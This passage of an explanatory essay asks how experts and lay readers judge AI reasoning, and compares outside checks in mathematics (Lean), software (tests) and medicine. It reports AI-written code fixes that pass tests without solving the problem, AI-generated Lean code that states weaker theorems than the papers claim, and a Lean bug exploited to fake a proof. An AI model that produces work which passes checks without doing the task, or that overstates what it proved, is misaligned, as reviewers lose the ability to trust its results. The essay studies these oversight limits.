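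Basic AI literacy clearly isn't enough. Participants in the hiring experiment averaged about 4.7 out of 5 on a quiz about AI, though it was easy (one answer was that basic calculators don't typically use AI). The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan knew both medicine and AI, and they still scored lower when the recommendations were flawed. To separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge, researchers would have to compare cardiologists who do and don't understand language models with AI engineers who know no cardiology.

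### What experts and lay readers notice

Experts and lay readers may react to different features of the same text, but the evidence comes from separate studies, so the contrasts below are inferences.

Lay readers do respond to contradictions. In a larger experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Experts can also find false statements that nothing else in the text contradicts. First Proof's referees, for example, found misused citations. Experts should therefore have the greatest advantage over lay readers when finding the error requires outside knowledge.

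Experts should notice omissions, such as the heparin missing from R1's treatment plan, more often than lay readers do. Park and colleagues report that readers overlooked the error and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of cases with an omission, about twice the rate for contradictions (14.5%) and invented details (13.0%). But experience did not help programmers judge assertions, some of which had incomplete comments, so experts may miss omissions too.

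Lay respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that clear explanations and an objective tone made them trust AI's answers more. Mathematicians' complaints about "proofs by intimidation" show that some experts notice a confident tone, though they may still be influenced by it.

The length of a model's reasoning may affect trust less than whether the model gives any. The hiring managers agreed with the model about equally often whether it gave one reason or three, and Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. Among experts, the surgeons who compared R1 with o1 did not rate R1's longer answers as more accurate.

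Both groups probably judge reasoning partly by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Lay readers' trust closely followed their agreement with the model's verdict, and the clinicians in Xu's study supposedly compared the model's diagnosis with their own. This habit protects experts mainly because their first opinion is more often right, so it would not help when a physician and a model make the same mistake.

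### Experts outside their specialty

An expert reading about another specialty loses that advantage and may behave more like a lay reader, but the evidence for this is indirect. The doctors and students misled by written explanations of chest X-rays were not specialist radiologists. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were not dermatologists. Among those physicians and the students in the study, people with more expertise in skin disease deferred less often. That result relies on the same doubtful measure, so it may show only that the people with more expertise knew more diagnoses.

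Experts reading outside their field probably don't judge reasoning exactly as lay readers do. A cardiologist may not recognise a rash but will know that some drugs cause rashes, and can ask when the patient started taking a drug. A mathematician can still be suspicious of a proof in an unfamiliar field if its hardest step is merely described as standard. Researchers could measure how much these general skills help by giving the same reasoning traces about skin disease to dermatologists, cardiologists and lay readers.

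## Checking an answer without relying on the reasoning

A cardiologist who can't judge a model's argument about a rash can still order a biopsy. The result is evidence for or against the diagnosis, regardless of how persuasive the argument was. On the outside-check view, tests like this protect experts better than careful reading does. But some fields have much better tests than others. A computer can now check every step of some proofs, and a developer can run a program in minutes, while a physician often has to act before any result arrives.

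### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to software called a proof assistant. Lean, the proof assistant used in most of the recent AI proofs, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

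Readers of an ordinary proof fill in small steps for themselves. For example, one sentence is enough to show that no positive whole numbers satisfy both a³ + b³ = c³ and a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. If the first equation holds, c is larger than a and b, so c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ > a⁴ + b⁴. A Lean proof has to justify every part of that sentence:

1. b³ is positive, so c³ is larger than a³, and c is therefore larger than a. The same argument shows that c is larger than b.
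2. c⁴ = c × c³ = c × (a³ + b³) = ca³ + cb³.
3. Since c is larger than a and b, ca³ is larger than a⁴ and cb³ is larger than b⁴.
4. c⁴ is therefore larger than a⁴ + b⁴, so the two can't be equal.

Even step 3 depends on a rule about multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number. Lean expands the whole argument into such rules and passes it to its kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

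Lean's kernel won't accept a misleading citation like those First Proof's referees found. The model would have to prove the cited result, find a proof in a library, or declare the result as an axiom. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use three standard axioms, so an invented "Quoted Theorem" would stand out in the list.

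Lean can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a tiny fake proof that exploited a fault in how Lean handled pieces of text. The trick was visible in the list of axioms, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner reports that such discoveries spiked briefly that year because AI models had become good at finding bugs. He has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug to fake a proof unless someone asked it to. Mathematicians guard against these bugs by running several independently written checkers on the same proof.

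### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians meant. Suppose someone asks a model to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. The model could write either of these statements, in which ∀ means "for all" and ¬ means "not":

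```lean
theorem intended : ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 2 < n →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

theorem weaker : ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    ¬ (∀ n, 2 < n → a^n + b^n = c^n)
```

The weaker statement rules out only numbers that solve the equation for every n above 2 at once. The four steps above prove it, because numbers that solve the equation for n = 3 can't also solve it for n = 4. Lean would correctly accept that short proof, but it doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

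In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. Buzzard counted about 38 of 290 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more. Still, a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper may trust an argument that no computer has checked, much as physicians using CORA trusted wrong answers that came with a citation that seemed to support them.

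The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well the check can work. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct.

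Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then accepted the proof. One of them, written by Breitner, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

Nobody had to follow the argument to establish that it was right. Experts had to judge only one short statement and the definitions behind it, so a persuasive but wrong step in the other 17 million lines could not have misled them. This is the best support in any of the three fields for checking an answer without relying on the reasoning.

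### What the proof teaches

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain and use elsewhere. They argue that a real solution needs both.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is so far mainly a logical one. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and placed the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

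Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others stated in classical terms, and proves none of those outright. Lean has verified the code but not the guide, so mathematicians who study the guide have to judge its steps themselves. If a step is wrong, the theorem is still true, but the reader has learned a false reason for it.

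Formal checking is also becoming practical for smaller results. Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* also describes how agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised a theorem about sums of three primes in three days. A mathematician who would once have skimmed a model's lemma before using it may soon be able to have it formally checked. Persuasive wrong proofs would then be much less dangerous, at least for readers who check that the lemma is the one they need.

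### What passing tests leave open

A developer's usual check is to run tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare what happens with what should happen. Passing shows that the code behaved as expected in the cases someone tried. For the refund program that silently skipped orders without a payer ID, a developer might write either of these tests:

```python
def test_refund_does_not_crash():
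    refund(guest_order)

def test_customer_gets_the_money():
    refund(guest_order)
    assert money_received(guest_order) == guest_order.amount
```

The bad patch passes the first test but fails the second. A developer who is thinking just about the crash will write only the first test, and rerunning it will not reveal the missing money.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much reviewers still find wrong with AI-written code after it passes tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, took AI-written fixes for real problems in three open-source Python projects. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 265 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had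 written each one.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their rejections reflect individual taste. METR therefore divided the approval rate for AI fixes by 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests aren't designed to measure. They rejected others because they judged that the fix did not solve the reported problem or that it broke something else. Tests should catch those faults, but the maintainers found them by reading the code. They had no reasoning traces, so the study supports reading the finished program but provides no evidence about reading the model's reasoning.

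Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. METR also had maintainers review 31 failed fixes for 27 problems. The review found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems, so a developer can usually trust a failed test.

The study probably overstates the gap for current agents. The models are now old, and each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use.

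### Why physicians have no comparable check

Medicine has no formal specification to check a treatment plan against, and a physician can't test the plan on a patient and then start over. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was right, because patients can recover despite the wrong treatment or die despite the right one.

| | Mathematics | Software | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available check | Proof assistant | Tests | Scans, laboratory tests, guidelines, a colleague's opinion |
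| What a good result establishes | The formal statement is true | The program works in the cases tried | The diagnosis or plan is more likely to be right |
| What the expert still has to judge | Whether the statement is the intended one | Cases nobody tried, and the quality of the code | Whether the result applies to this patient |
| When the result arrives | Before anyone relies on the proof | Usually before release | Sometimes after treatment has to start |

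Physicians have partial checks. In the potassium case, a second blood sample would have shown whether burst red cells had distorted the potassium reading, but waiting for the laboratory could have killed the patient. A guideline is quicker to consult and would have shown that R1 had left out heparin, though it describes typical patients and may not cover someone with three diseases at once.

### Three other models as a check

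In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested a check applied while physicians are making a diagnosis. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without warnings about the reliability of ChatGPT-5.1's advice. All the physicians could consult the advice, but the researchers had planted a serious error in it for three of the cases. The trial's registration, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, required participants to have at least ten hours of training in language models.

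Physicians in the group with warnings saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

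This is good evidence that the warnings helped, but the interval includes anything from a trivial benefit to a large one. The result also doesn't distinguish between two explanations. The traffic light may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad, which would raise their d′. Or the warnings may have made them more sceptical of all the advice, which would help when half of the cases contain a planted error but could do harm when nearly all the advice is right.

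#### When the light is wrong

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how physicians did when the traffic light was wrong. A red light could lead a physician to abandon correct advice, but a green light on wrong advice is probably more dangerous because it looks like independent confirmation, as with CORA's citations.

How often a wrong answer gets a green light depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes. In this invented example, 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and the light is either green or red. It wrongly turns red for 8 of the 80 right ones.

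| | Other models rarely share the mistake | Other models often share it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with a red light | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Wrong recommendations with a green light | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All green lights | 77 | 87 |
| Chance that a green-lit recommendation is wrong | 6% | 17% |

Without any light, the chance is 20%. If the models often share mistakes, the physician therefore learns almost nothing from a green light, although it looks just as reassuring.

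The trial probably resembles the first column more than ordinary practice does, because the researchers planted its errors and the three other models were not especially likely to share them. Models from different companies do make some of the same mistakes when nobody plants them. R1 and o1, for instance, both had outdated information about the cancer drug adagrasib. Three other models with the same outdated information would have approved an answer based on it.

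### Finding out where the answer went wrong

Supporters of the inspection view can reply that experts still need to read the reasoning, because outside checks show that something failed but seldom where or why. A physician who sees a red light still doesn't know whether the diagnosis or the dose is wrong. The second refund test shows that the customer got no money, but the cause is in the checkout code, which that test never runs.

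Lean is more precise because it marks where a proof fails, but it can't show whether the idea is worth saving. In 1993, two months after specialists began checking Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. A proof assistant could also have found the gap, but Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. He succeeded when he saw that an approach he had abandoned earlier could fill the gap.

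The reply is convincing for cases where an expert has to repair a wrong answer, though the expert may need to read the code, the scan or the proof more than the model's trace. The trace is most useful when it suggests what to check. A developer who reads "Checkout always saves the ID" can open the checkout code, and a physician who reads "Haemolysed sample?" can send another blood sample to the laboratory.

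Reading the reasoning after a failed check does less to protect experts from being misled, because they already know that something is wrong. A wrong answer that passes the check is harder to catch. A physician who sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis has little reason to open the reasoning trace, and may have no other way to find the mistake unless they already know the right diagnosis.
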